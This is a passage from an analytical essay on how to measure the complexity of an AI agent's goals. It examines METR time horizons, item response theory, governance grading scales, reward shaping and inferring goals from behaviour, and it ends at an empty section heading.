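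Human time is a much poorer predictor of success on a single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If complexity is measured by human time, these tasks are about equally complex, so their complexity barely helps predict which of them GPT-5 can do.

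Horizons also differ between domains. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but from different starting points, and expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So a model with a horizon of a week in programming can't be assumed to do a week's work in other fields.

### Whose time counts

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real repairs from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI agents did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense, since the agents were also new to the project. But it means the same repair can be a ten-minute goal or a three-hour goal, depending on whose time is used.

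Another problem is that METR averages only the successful human attempts, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By comparison, when METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent horizons fell by at most 20%.

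The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. The measure is therefore better for tracking progress than for judging how complex any one goal is. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

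### Messy tasks and judgement

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A person may need about the same time to pass the tests as to produce work a colleague would accept, even if these count as different goals.

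Recent results are consistent with this. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for employees. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 nearly met the standard that every model had clearly missed a year earlier.

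In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that AI agents performed unevenly on its own researchers' tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

A success rate of 46% at around three hours suggests a horizon of about three hours, roughly a thirteenth of a working week. If three hours is how long the work takes OpenAI's own staff, who know the code, the difference between maintainers and contractors could explain the whole gap. It probably couldn't explain the larger gaps that the investor Ramez Naam calculated, which Faisal also reports. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon for real work at 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while estimates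 from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

### Inferring difficulty from who succeeds

Psychologists who design exams seldom time anyone to find out how hard a question is. They use item response theory, which infers the difficulty of each question from who gets it right. In a common version,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates.

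Suppose a = 1 and a group of equally able people answers question A correctly 80% of the time and question B 50% of the time. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B, so B is harder by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 units. Real candidates differ in ability, so a statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that make the recorded answers most probable. A question that only the best candidates answer correctly gets a high difficulty b.

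METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. As Kwa and colleagues point out, METR takes difficulty from human completion times, while item response theory estimates it from the test results. Those estimates can therefore show that a task that takes people three hours is trivial for machines. But they measure difficulty only for whoever took the test. The results put no upper limit on b if nobody succeeds, and no lower limit if everybody does.

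Nguyen and Fithian (2026) check METR's scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and fitting a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

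*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using AI models' performance on a task to predict how long it would take people. Researchers would then not need a new human study for every benchmark. But the predictions are reliable only if human and machine difficulty remain correlated, and they will be misleading wherever the two are not.

### Demand scales

Neither a time nor a value of b explains why a task is hard. Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using 18 rubrics. Each rubric is a written description of how much a task demands of some ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o, a language model, applies the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same scales to choose smaller test sets, says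 the ratings run from 0 to 5.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models. Someone who knows a task's demands and a model's record at each level of demand can predict whether the model will succeed at a question it hasn't tried. These predictions were better than those of systems trained on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Being able to predict success in advance is an advantage over timing people, because a score for a goal is most valuable before anyone has attempted it.

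The scales give each goal a separate score for each demand instead of a single overall score. Copying out the random digits would score low on almost every demand except attention, and winning at Go would score high on reasoning and low on verbal expression. An assessor would usually have to decide how much each demand counts to say which of two goals is more complex.

### Where people and machines differ

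Multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, that is about five and a half hours, not counting the additions. A laptop can do it in less than a thousandth of a second. A person recognises a friend's face in under a second, but programmers worked for decades before computers could do it reliably. Measured by the time a person needs, the multiplication is more than ten thousand times as complex as recognising the face, but for most of the history of computing, recognising the face was harder for machines. Ord mentions less extreme cases in current AI, such as spatial reasoning problems that are easy for people but hard for models.

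Tools remove part of this mismatch. METR generally gives people the same tools as the agents, and with a computer anyone can do the multiplication in a minute or two. The score then measures difficulty for a person with particular equipment, so an assessor has to specify that equipment. Ordinary tools don't reduce the mismatch for recognising faces, because people already do that almost without effort.

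We can't measure how long a goal takes people if no person has achieved it. Before October 2026, nobody could have timed a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the simpler proofs that researchers found afterwards don't tell us how long people would have needed without OpenAI's proof. Other goals are impossible for an unaided person in any amount of time, such as catching moths in complete darkness by listening for echoes, as a bat does. It seems odd to call the bat's goal infinitely complex for that reason.

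People who use time horizons can reply that a practical measure doesn't have to be universal. METR doesn't claim that its figures apply to every kind of task, or to other animals such as bats. Cotra, who works there, values the time horizon as a way to make benchmark results intuitive. It is also more useful than Kolmogorov complexity for deciding which programming jobs to give an AI agent.

I think this reply works for that purpose if people keep the measure within its limits, but they often don't. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The reply is weaker as a defence of a definition of intelligence, because if "complex" means "slow for an unaided person", a pocket calculator routinely achieves complex goals.

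### The five goals in human time

METR times people who already have the relevant skills. This leaves out the time it takes to learn them, which is sometimes most of what makes a goal hard. An interpreter needs one minute to interpret a minute of speech, but someone who doesn't know the language would first need years to learn it. The table therefore gives the time for a person who has the skill and shows how another reasonable way of counting would change it.

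| Goal | Time for a skilled person | Counted differently |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 2 seconds | About the same |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | 10 seconds, for a lucky guess | About 350,000 years, if wrong guesses count |
| Win at Go | A few hours | A decade or more, with training |
| Type out a million random digits | About 70 hours | About 4 minutes, if 1,000 typists share the list |
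| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | About 290 hours | 10 minutes, if a program may make the moves |

The lock shows an extreme effect of leaving out failures. The rare person who guesses the code takes ten seconds, so if we average only the successful attempts, the goal looks hardly harder than the lamp. The second figure is the average time until a correct guess if each try takes ten seconds and the lock has a new random code each time.

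The digits take 70 hours at four a second, not counting the time to find and correct mistakes. METR wouldn't count this as a 70-hour task, because it excludes work that people can easily split into independent pieces. Under its rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Tower of Hanoi is harder to split, since a disc can't move until the ones above it have moved, but a person with a computer can write a program to solve it in minutes.

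Winning at Go ranks far above copying digits, as most people would expect, but only if we include the effort of learning. Otherwise it ranks below copying, as it did when we counted steps. The medical exam ranks above the light switch either way, because it takes hours to sit and years to prepare for.

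## Complexity as a graded judgement on several features

Two goals can each take a skilled person a week but be complex for different reasons. One may consist of hundreds of simple steps in a fixed order, while the other requires a few decisions that trade off cost, safety and speed. People who write about AI governance (the rules and institutions that control how companies build and use AI) tend to treat complexity as a combination of such features, and to judge its degree rather than calculate it.

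### OpenAI's two questions

The approach goes back to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper defines a system's agenticness as how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct supervision, which is close to Goertzel's wording. It splits agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

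They assess goal complexity by asking how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. In their example, a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law".

The difficulty of a system's goals and the range of goals it can achieve are separate quantities, but the example doesn't show this because the first system does better on both. A program that only plays Go achieves one goal that is very hard for people. A phone assistant that sets timers, plays songs and reads out the weather achieves many easy ones. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining difficulty and range, so we can't tell which of these two systems has the greater goal complexity.

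Only the first question is about a goal. Range is a property of the system. Winning at Go, for example, stays the same goal if a developer adds unrelated abilities to the program. Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with counting range as part of agenticness.

A more useful suggestion is to let a goal include target levels of reliability, speed and safety. "Switch on the lamp" and "have the lamp on within a second of every request for ten years" have different acceptable outcomes, and the second may require a backup power supply.

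### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's maze

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat range as a separate dimension, which they call generality. Their other three dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment) and goal complexity. *Nature* published a later version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, in August 2026.

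They compare a complex goal to a maze. A maze is more complex when the path to the exit has more steps, when each junction offers more choices, when the traveller must do several things in parallel, and when the maze is larger overall. Some mazes fork, so the traveller has to reach several intermediate points, perhaps in a set order. A goal can also change while the agent pursues it, as if the maze's walls moved.

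Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to make this more exact. An assessor can break a goal into layers, with a broad aim at the top, subgoals below it and single actions at the bottom. Another option is to use the length of the plan, compared with what people typically need, for which they cite METR's time horizons. (METR measures working time, which isn't the same as the number of steps.)

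They also treat multiple objectives and constraints as making a goal more complex. A search drone that has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a more complex goal than one that only has to cover ground. They consider "achieve X without letting Y happen" more complex than "achieve X".

The claim about constraints is nearly right if "complex" means difficult. Any plan that achieves X without Y also achieves X, so adding a constraint can't make a goal easier. It may not make the goal harder either, as with "switch on the lamp without putting out the sun". But a constraint can make a goal much shorter to describe. A goal for the 20-tile floor that follows no rule needs the million-bit table. If we add the constraint that every tile must be clean, at most one pattern is left, and a line of code can replace the table.

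In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list four formal measures that could replace judgement:

- Kolmogorov complexity.
- Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is.
- The computing time and memory needed to achieve the goal.
- The number of interacting parts in a system and how irregularly they affect one another, a measure from systems theory.

They don't choose between these measures, although the choice would change the rankings. For example, the list of random digits would rank near the top on the first measure and near the bottom on the third.

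### Six levels and four scores

Their scale has six levels:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0, none | It has no goal, and so isn't an agent |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursue a single unified goal fairly directly |
| GC.2, low | Pursue a single unified goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3, intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
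| GC.4, high | Break a complex goal into many different subgoals, which it has to balance and put in order and which may be hard in themselves |
| GC.5, unbounded | Do all of this, generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives |

The levels describe agents, so a goal gets a level only indirectly, through what an agent must do to pursue it. Three of the descriptions also use the word "complex", so the assessor has to decide what it means.

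Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gets GC.2 because it pursues one goal, to maximise its chance of winning, through a complex sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5, without tools, gets GC.3 because it responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to tools such as a web browser, gets GC.4 because it can coordinate several objectives and carry out longer sequences of actions. Waymo's driverless car also gets GC.4, because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort.

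So answering chat requests ranks above mastering Go. This is surprising by their own account, since they use Go to illustrate how large a maze can be. They also say goal complexity matters partly because it can unlock superhuman performance, and give AlphaGo as an example.

The score for ChatGPT-3.5 looks like a mistake. GC.3 requires an agent to break complex goals into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. They justify the score by the variety of requests ChatGPT-3.5 can handle, which they already count under generality.

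AlphaGo's score depends on how its goal is described. A Go player also has to balance subgoals, such as securing a corner, rescuing a weak group of stones and attacking the opponent's. Waymo's engineers could combine safety, speed and comfort into a single utility function with fixed weights, and the car would then have one unified goal too. The scale has no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

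A better defence of ranking chat above Go is that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the scale to help regulators judge how hard it is to check what an agent has done. Anyone who knows the rules can see whether AlphaGo won, but it may take a lawyer to see whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound. If that is the scale's purpose, though, its levels should reflect how hard the result is to check. Counting subgoals is a poor substitute, because the Tower of Hanoi can have a million of them and you can still check the result by glancing at the pegs.

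### P, NP and undecidable problems

In further footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link most of the levels to classes from computational complexity theory. GC.1 goals typically correspond to problems in P, which a computer can solve quickly. GC.3 and GC.4 goals often correspond to problems in NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. GC.5 includes problems beyond these classes, such as undecidable problems, for which no program gives the right answer in every case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no class for GC.2.

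The classes fit the levels badly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and no one has proved that the two classes differ, so "in NP" doesn't mean "harder than GC.1". GC.3 and GC.4 share a class, so the classes can't separate them. The original scale gives GC.2 no class. *Defining AI Agents*, the 2026 survey by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent, reprints the scale and puts GC.2 in P. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of a GC.2 goal is Go, which is provably outside P when the board can be any size.

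Undecidable problems make a strange top level, because an AI agent is a program and no program can solve them in general. Interpreting a vague request is a different kind of problem. If someone asks for "a nice birthday party", the difficulty is finding out what they would like.

The link to NP also conflicts with the purpose of the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that verification gets harder as goals become more complex, but NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They hedge these links with words like "typically" and "often", and the levels would lose little if the links were removed.

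### The five goals on the scale

We can grade a goal instead of an agent by taking the lowest level that seems to describe what pursuing the goal involves. The last column gives another defensible reading.

| Goal | Level | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | GC.1 | None |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | GC.1, since the agent enters one code | None |
| Type out a million random digits | GC.1, since the agent repeats one simple action | GC.3, with each digit as a subgoal |
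| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | GC.2, as a long sequence of moves towards one goal | GC.4, with each smaller stack as a subgoal to put in order |
| Win at Go | GC.2, as for AlphaGo | GC.4, if the player balances attack, defence and territory |

The first readings give a sensible order, except that the lock gets the same level as the lamp because the scale doesn't account for luck. The copying task is near the bottom, where most people would expect it. But rewording can move three of the five goals by two levels without changing which outcomes are acceptable. The scale does still rank the medical exam above the light switch, and anyone can apply it in a few minutes.

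### Later scales

Bent's earlier paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, has only three grades for goals. A warehouse system that changes its approach when urgent orders arrive is at the lowest grade, called threshold. A project assistant that balances deadlines against workload is intermediate. An advanced system forms abstract goals, such as developing a student's critical thinking, and works out how to pursue them.

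A system must first qualify as an agent, which requires a lasting effect on its environment, some memory of the environment's state, and goals that it pursues in several steps and adapts to circumstances. Simple chatbots don't qualify, so a system like ChatGPT-3.5 without tools would get no grade, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it above AlphaGo. Bent gives an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner the threshold grade for goals, although the European expert group meant its cleaning robot to have a complex goal. Bent calls these ratings "purely illustrative" and hopes that later research will make measurement possible.

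A year later, there was still no measure of goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote that a goal's complexity is easy to articulate at an intuitive level, but Lassiter and Bent find this difficult. Lassiter and Bent's survey gives formulas for how often an agent completes its goals, how quickly it does so and how well it recovers from errors, but for goal complexity it gives only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's features and levels.

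A formula for complexity doesn't help unless someone checks that it behaves sensibly. *Formalizing Autonomy and Complexity in Agentic Systems*, a blog post, scores each decision between 0 and 1 by how many variables it involves and how varied they are, then multiplies the scores to get a total for the project. Designing a login system scores 0.50, and predicting the next line of code scores 0.11. But each added decision that scores below 1 lowers the total, so a project with four decisions as hard as the login system scores about 0.06, less than predicting one line of code.

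*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures the complexity of each task by breaking recordings of agents at work into a hierarchy of steps. It then defines an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which the agent still succeeds often enough. This keeps the task's complexity separate from the agent's autonomy, much as METR's time horizons do, and avoids the confusion between goals and systems that began with OpenAI's definition.

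### The case for workable categories

A regulator has to decide how much scrutiny a product needs, often before it is widely used. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help with this, and timing people is often too expensive. A rough grade that an official can assign from a product's documentation may be more useful than an exact quantity that no one can measure. Car regulators already use six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their autonomy scale.

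To calculate a newborn baby's Apgar score, doctors rate five signs, including heart rate and breathing, from 0 to 2 each and add up the ratings. No theorem justifies this total, but it helps doctors quickly identify babies who need help, and studies have found that babies with very low scores are much more likely to die. A graded judgement on several features can therefore be a good measure if someone checks it against outcomes.

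*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what a workable test of goal complexity might look like. To be included, an agent had to work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls (uses of other software, such as a search engine or a calendar) by itself. This is a low bar for a criterion that the paper illustrates with the goal "make money", since an agent can meet the three-call requirement by finding a flight, checking a diary and sending an email. But two people who apply the test will probably agree on whether an agent passes.

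Clear boundaries matter more once a law depends on them. If agents at GC.4 needed expensive monitoring and those at GC.2 didn't, companies would have a reason to describe their products as having a single unified goal. Bent makes the related point that policymakers may write rules around vague or obsolete definitions, and notes that public policy work already cites a definition borrowed from OpenAI.

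Regulators could also leave goal complexity out of their assessments. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) assesses agents by how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how persistently they pursue their goals. Regulators may be able to observe these features more easily than the structure of a goal.

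### Whether raters agree

The case for graded judgement depends on different people giving similar grades. Neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nor Bent reports testing whether they do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that someone still has to choose and validate metrics for each dimension.

The closest evidence concerns other scales. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks needed. At least two experts rated each task, with extra reviews to keep their ratings close together. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

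α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The results were 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement, so the experts disagreed almost half as much as they would have by chance. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Goal complexity seems no easier to judge than these two properties.

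Raters can agree more closely on some tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that every evaluation of AI agents should report how well its raters agree. It cites WebArena Verified, a set of tests for agents that use websites, whose annotators reached 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs of raters. Staufer and colleagues had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 entries in their index, but most entries are facts about a product, such as its price or release date, and the second annotator reviewed the first one's work.

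Agreement between raters wouldn't show that their grades are correct, since they could all make the same mistake about ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo. Zhou and colleagues' demand scales have stronger support because ratings on them predict which questions a model will answer correctly. A similar study of goal complexity would be fairly cheap. Twenty people could separately grade fifty goals, some of them repeated in different words. The researchers could then compare the grades with how often AI agents achieve each goal.

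## Whether a goal can be separated from the agent and its environment

A goal is less clearly distinct from the agent and its environment than it seems. Every criterion so far has assumed that there is a definite goal to measure, separate from both.

### The ant and the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant only heads for its nest and walks round obstacles, but its winding path, drawn on paper, would look like the product of a complicated mind. Simon concluded that the complexity of the path comes mostly from the beach, and suggested that the same may be true of human behaviour.

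In Kolmogorov's terms,

K(path) ≤ K(beach) + K(rule the ant follows) + c,

where c covers the instructions for simulating the walk. The rule is short, so nearly all the information in a long winding path must come from the beach. On a flat floor, the same ant with the same goal would walk in a straight line.

The description of the goal, "reach the nest", is the same length on the beach and on the floor, but the number of steps and the journey time differ. Criteria based on steps, search or working time therefore measure the goal and the environment together.

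In Go, the difficulty of winning depends on the opponent, who is part of the player's environment. Describing the test for a win takes about 10,000 bits, whoever the opponent is. A player can beat an opponent who always passes by placing one stone and then passing, but beating a professional takes years of training. When people call winning at Go a complex goal, they usually mean that the opponent is hard to beat.

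An assessor could move the opponent into the goal by calling it "beat a professional", but it matters where information sits. "Open the lock" leaves the 40-bit code in the environment, while "set the switches to this code" puts it in the goal. The total amount of information is about the same, but an agent normally knows its goal and has to discover its environment, so the second task is trivial and the first is nearly hopeless. (Legg and Hutter avoid the division by having the environment hand out the rewards.)

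The boundary between agent and environment raises a similar problem. Suppose a Go player has a strong Go program on a phone. If the phone is part of the environment, the player only has to copy moves from a screen to win. If the phone is part of the agent, winning is as hard as before and the agent is very good at it. An assessor measuring difficulty has to fix this boundary first, and should score "win at Go against this opponent, with this equipment" rather than "win at Go".

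### Many reward functions for one goal

Description length avoids most of these problems, but it has another when the goal is a reward function. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent during training, which can change what the agent ends up doing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

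Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. R′ and R have the same optimal policies in every environment.

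The theorem holds because the added terms cancel. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects an extra

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. (Without discounting, the theorem holds only if the task also ends in a state with potential zero.) The cyclist would now lose on the way back what it gained on the way out.

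Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can lead to worse policies in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this holds even when the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves.

The theorem is a problem for measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its reward function. On the floor with 20 tiles, a line of code can express a reward function R that gives one point for every step at which all the tiles are clean. If each of the 1,048,576 patterns of clean and dirty tiles is then given a random 32-bit potential, the table of potentials takes about 33.6 million bits. R′ can't be much shorter, because subtracting R from R′ recovers the table. Using 64-bit potentials doubles the length, and longer numbers can increase it without limit, while the optimal policies stay the same.

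The obvious repair is to score a reward function by its shortest equivalent:

K*(R) = min { K(R″) : R″ is equivalent to R }.

The random table then no longer counts toward the goal's complexity. Searching through all the equivalents may not even be necessary, because *Calculus on MDPs* gives a rule for picking one reward function from each family whose members differ only by potential shaping. If a short program can apply the rule, the function it picks must have a description nearly as short as that of the shortest member of the family. Applying the rule to that shortest member gives the same function, so describing it takes at most as many bits as describing the shortest member and the rule together.

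But the repair depends on what "equivalent" means. In a corridor with a charger at the right-hand end, "reach the charger" and "go as far right as you can" have the same optimal policy, but in another building they would lead a robot to different places. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies, of which potentials are only one kind. If agreement in one environment is enough to make two rewards equivalent, the shortest formula may describe a different goal from the one the designer intended. Requiring agreement in every environment the agent might meet is safer, but the assessor then has to specify those environments.

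Potentials also affect how hard a goal is to learn. As Klassen points out, learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the best total reward an agent can expect from s onwards. The best action is then whichever brings the most immediate reward, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. In Go, this would be like telling a beginner after every move whether it had spoiled the chance of winning. The optimal policies would be the same as for a single reward at the end of the game, but the beginner would improve much faster.

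### Many goals for one behaviour

Sometimes an assessor sees only what a system does and has to work out its goal. Any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa is behaving optimally if its goal is to be stuck there. Every behaviour is also optimal under a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value.

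Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring simple explanations fails to exclude such goals when the observed agent may be irrational. They split the agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The observed policy is π = p(R). An observer who knows π completely still has to decide how to split it into p and R.

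Suppose that Ana takes an umbrella when it rains, except on Mondays. At least five pairs fit this behaviour:

| What Ana wants | How Ana plans |
|---|---|
| To have the umbrella when it rains, and only then | Sensibly, but forgets the umbrella on Mondays |
| Nothing | Follows this exact habit, whatever the reward |
| To follow this exact habit | Always takes the best action |
| To break this exact habit | Always takes the worst action |
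| To lack the umbrella when it rains, and only then | Reverses the wish, then plans as in the top row |

Every pair makes the same predictions for every possible day, so watching Ana for longer won't help.

Simplicity doesn't help much either. Write (habit, 0) for the pair in which Ana wants nothing. A program can build this pair by adding a few instructions to the policy. It can also build the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward. So for every such pair, including the sensible one,

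K(habit, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

Both constants are small on a reasonable reference machine. The same reasoning applies to the pairs in which Ana wants to follow or break the exact habit. The reversed pair in the bottom row needs little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for real people, the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to determine how irrational every action is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would imply a precise size for the effect in each case. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and the same person's judgment varies between occasions, so choosing one pair seems to add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

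A critic replied that this shows only that the sensible pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. If people's brains do apply a planner to a reward, "apply p to R" may be the shortest description of what they do. Each absurd pair would then contain the sensible pair plus extra instructions, so a search that began with the shortest descriptions would find the sensible pair first. The critic added that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it works well, because anyone can also split the history of the universe into absurd laws and absurd initial conditions.

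Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. A file that unpacks to two large pictures must be bigger than one that unpacks to only the first, unless there is a simple way to derive the second picture from the first. The sensible pair yields both a person's behaviour and a complete record of their mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to derive the mistakes from the behaviour. Armstrong also rejected the parallel with physics. Unlimited data and computing power would let a physicist make every prediction they needed, but someone who could predict everything Ana would ever do would still have to choose between the five pairs.

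The critic is right that the conjecture is unproved, and that we can learn more from a pair than from a policy without needing a longer description. But even if the critic is right about brains, the sensible pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits shorter than the pair in which Ana wants nothing. Two minus signs make the reversed pair 16 bits longer than the sensible one in Python. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, the sensible pair is about 65,000 times as likely as the reversed one. But changing the programming language can easily alter lengths by more than 16 bits.

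Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge one another. A goal inferred from behaviour therefore has a definite complexity only once the observer has made such assumptions. This doesn't affect a goal that an examiner sets in advance.

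### Kosoy's measure

The utility function that rewards whatever a system did takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. A measure of goal-directedness can therefore exclude it by charging the system for the length of its goal. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a measure of this kind. For a system G and a utility function U, it calculates

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr( U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ).

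G* is the policy the system actually follows, π is a policy drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and U(⌈G⌉, π) is how well things would go, according to U, if the system followed π instead. The formula is the one for optimisation power, with policies in place of outcomes. If one random policy in a million does as well as the system, g is about 20 bits. The system counts as pursuing U only to the extent that g exceeds K(U).

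If the shortest program for a system's policy takes 1,000 bits, and we draw policies by writing random programs, the chance of drawing that policy is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. So g is about 1,000 for the utility function that rewards only this behaviour. But K(U) is also about 1,000, so the credit is roughly zero. Copying the random digits also gets little credit, because "type the next digit on the sheet" is a short policy, and a program that compares the copy with the sheet is about as long.

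Go illustrates a weakness of counting only program length. A short program can find the best move by searching every possible game and testing for a win. It is only slightly longer than the test itself, so g can't exceed K(U) by much, however well a Go player does. One of Kosoy's definitions therefore also counts a policy's memory use and the logarithm of its computing time. If each doubling of time adds one bit, going through 10¹⁷² positions would add about 570 bits to the exhaustive program's total, and g could be that much higher for a good player.

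Kosoy's research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), interprets a later version of the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. In answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, it proposes that an observer should attribute to an agent the utility functions on which it scores highest, which will typically exclude contrived ones. A rock has no natural choice of utility function, but Kosoy expects the choice to become more stable for systems with high scores. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour almost completely determines its utility function. This turned out to be false as stated, though other versions might be true.

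The measure assumes that a system is good at getting what it wants, so it makes no allowance for someone who reliably fails to. If Ana wanted to get wet but always chose the actions least likely to get her wet, most random policies would score higher than hers on that utility function, and an observer using the measure would never attribute that goal to her. Few people would object to this assumption, but it is a normative one, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

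### Agents and devices

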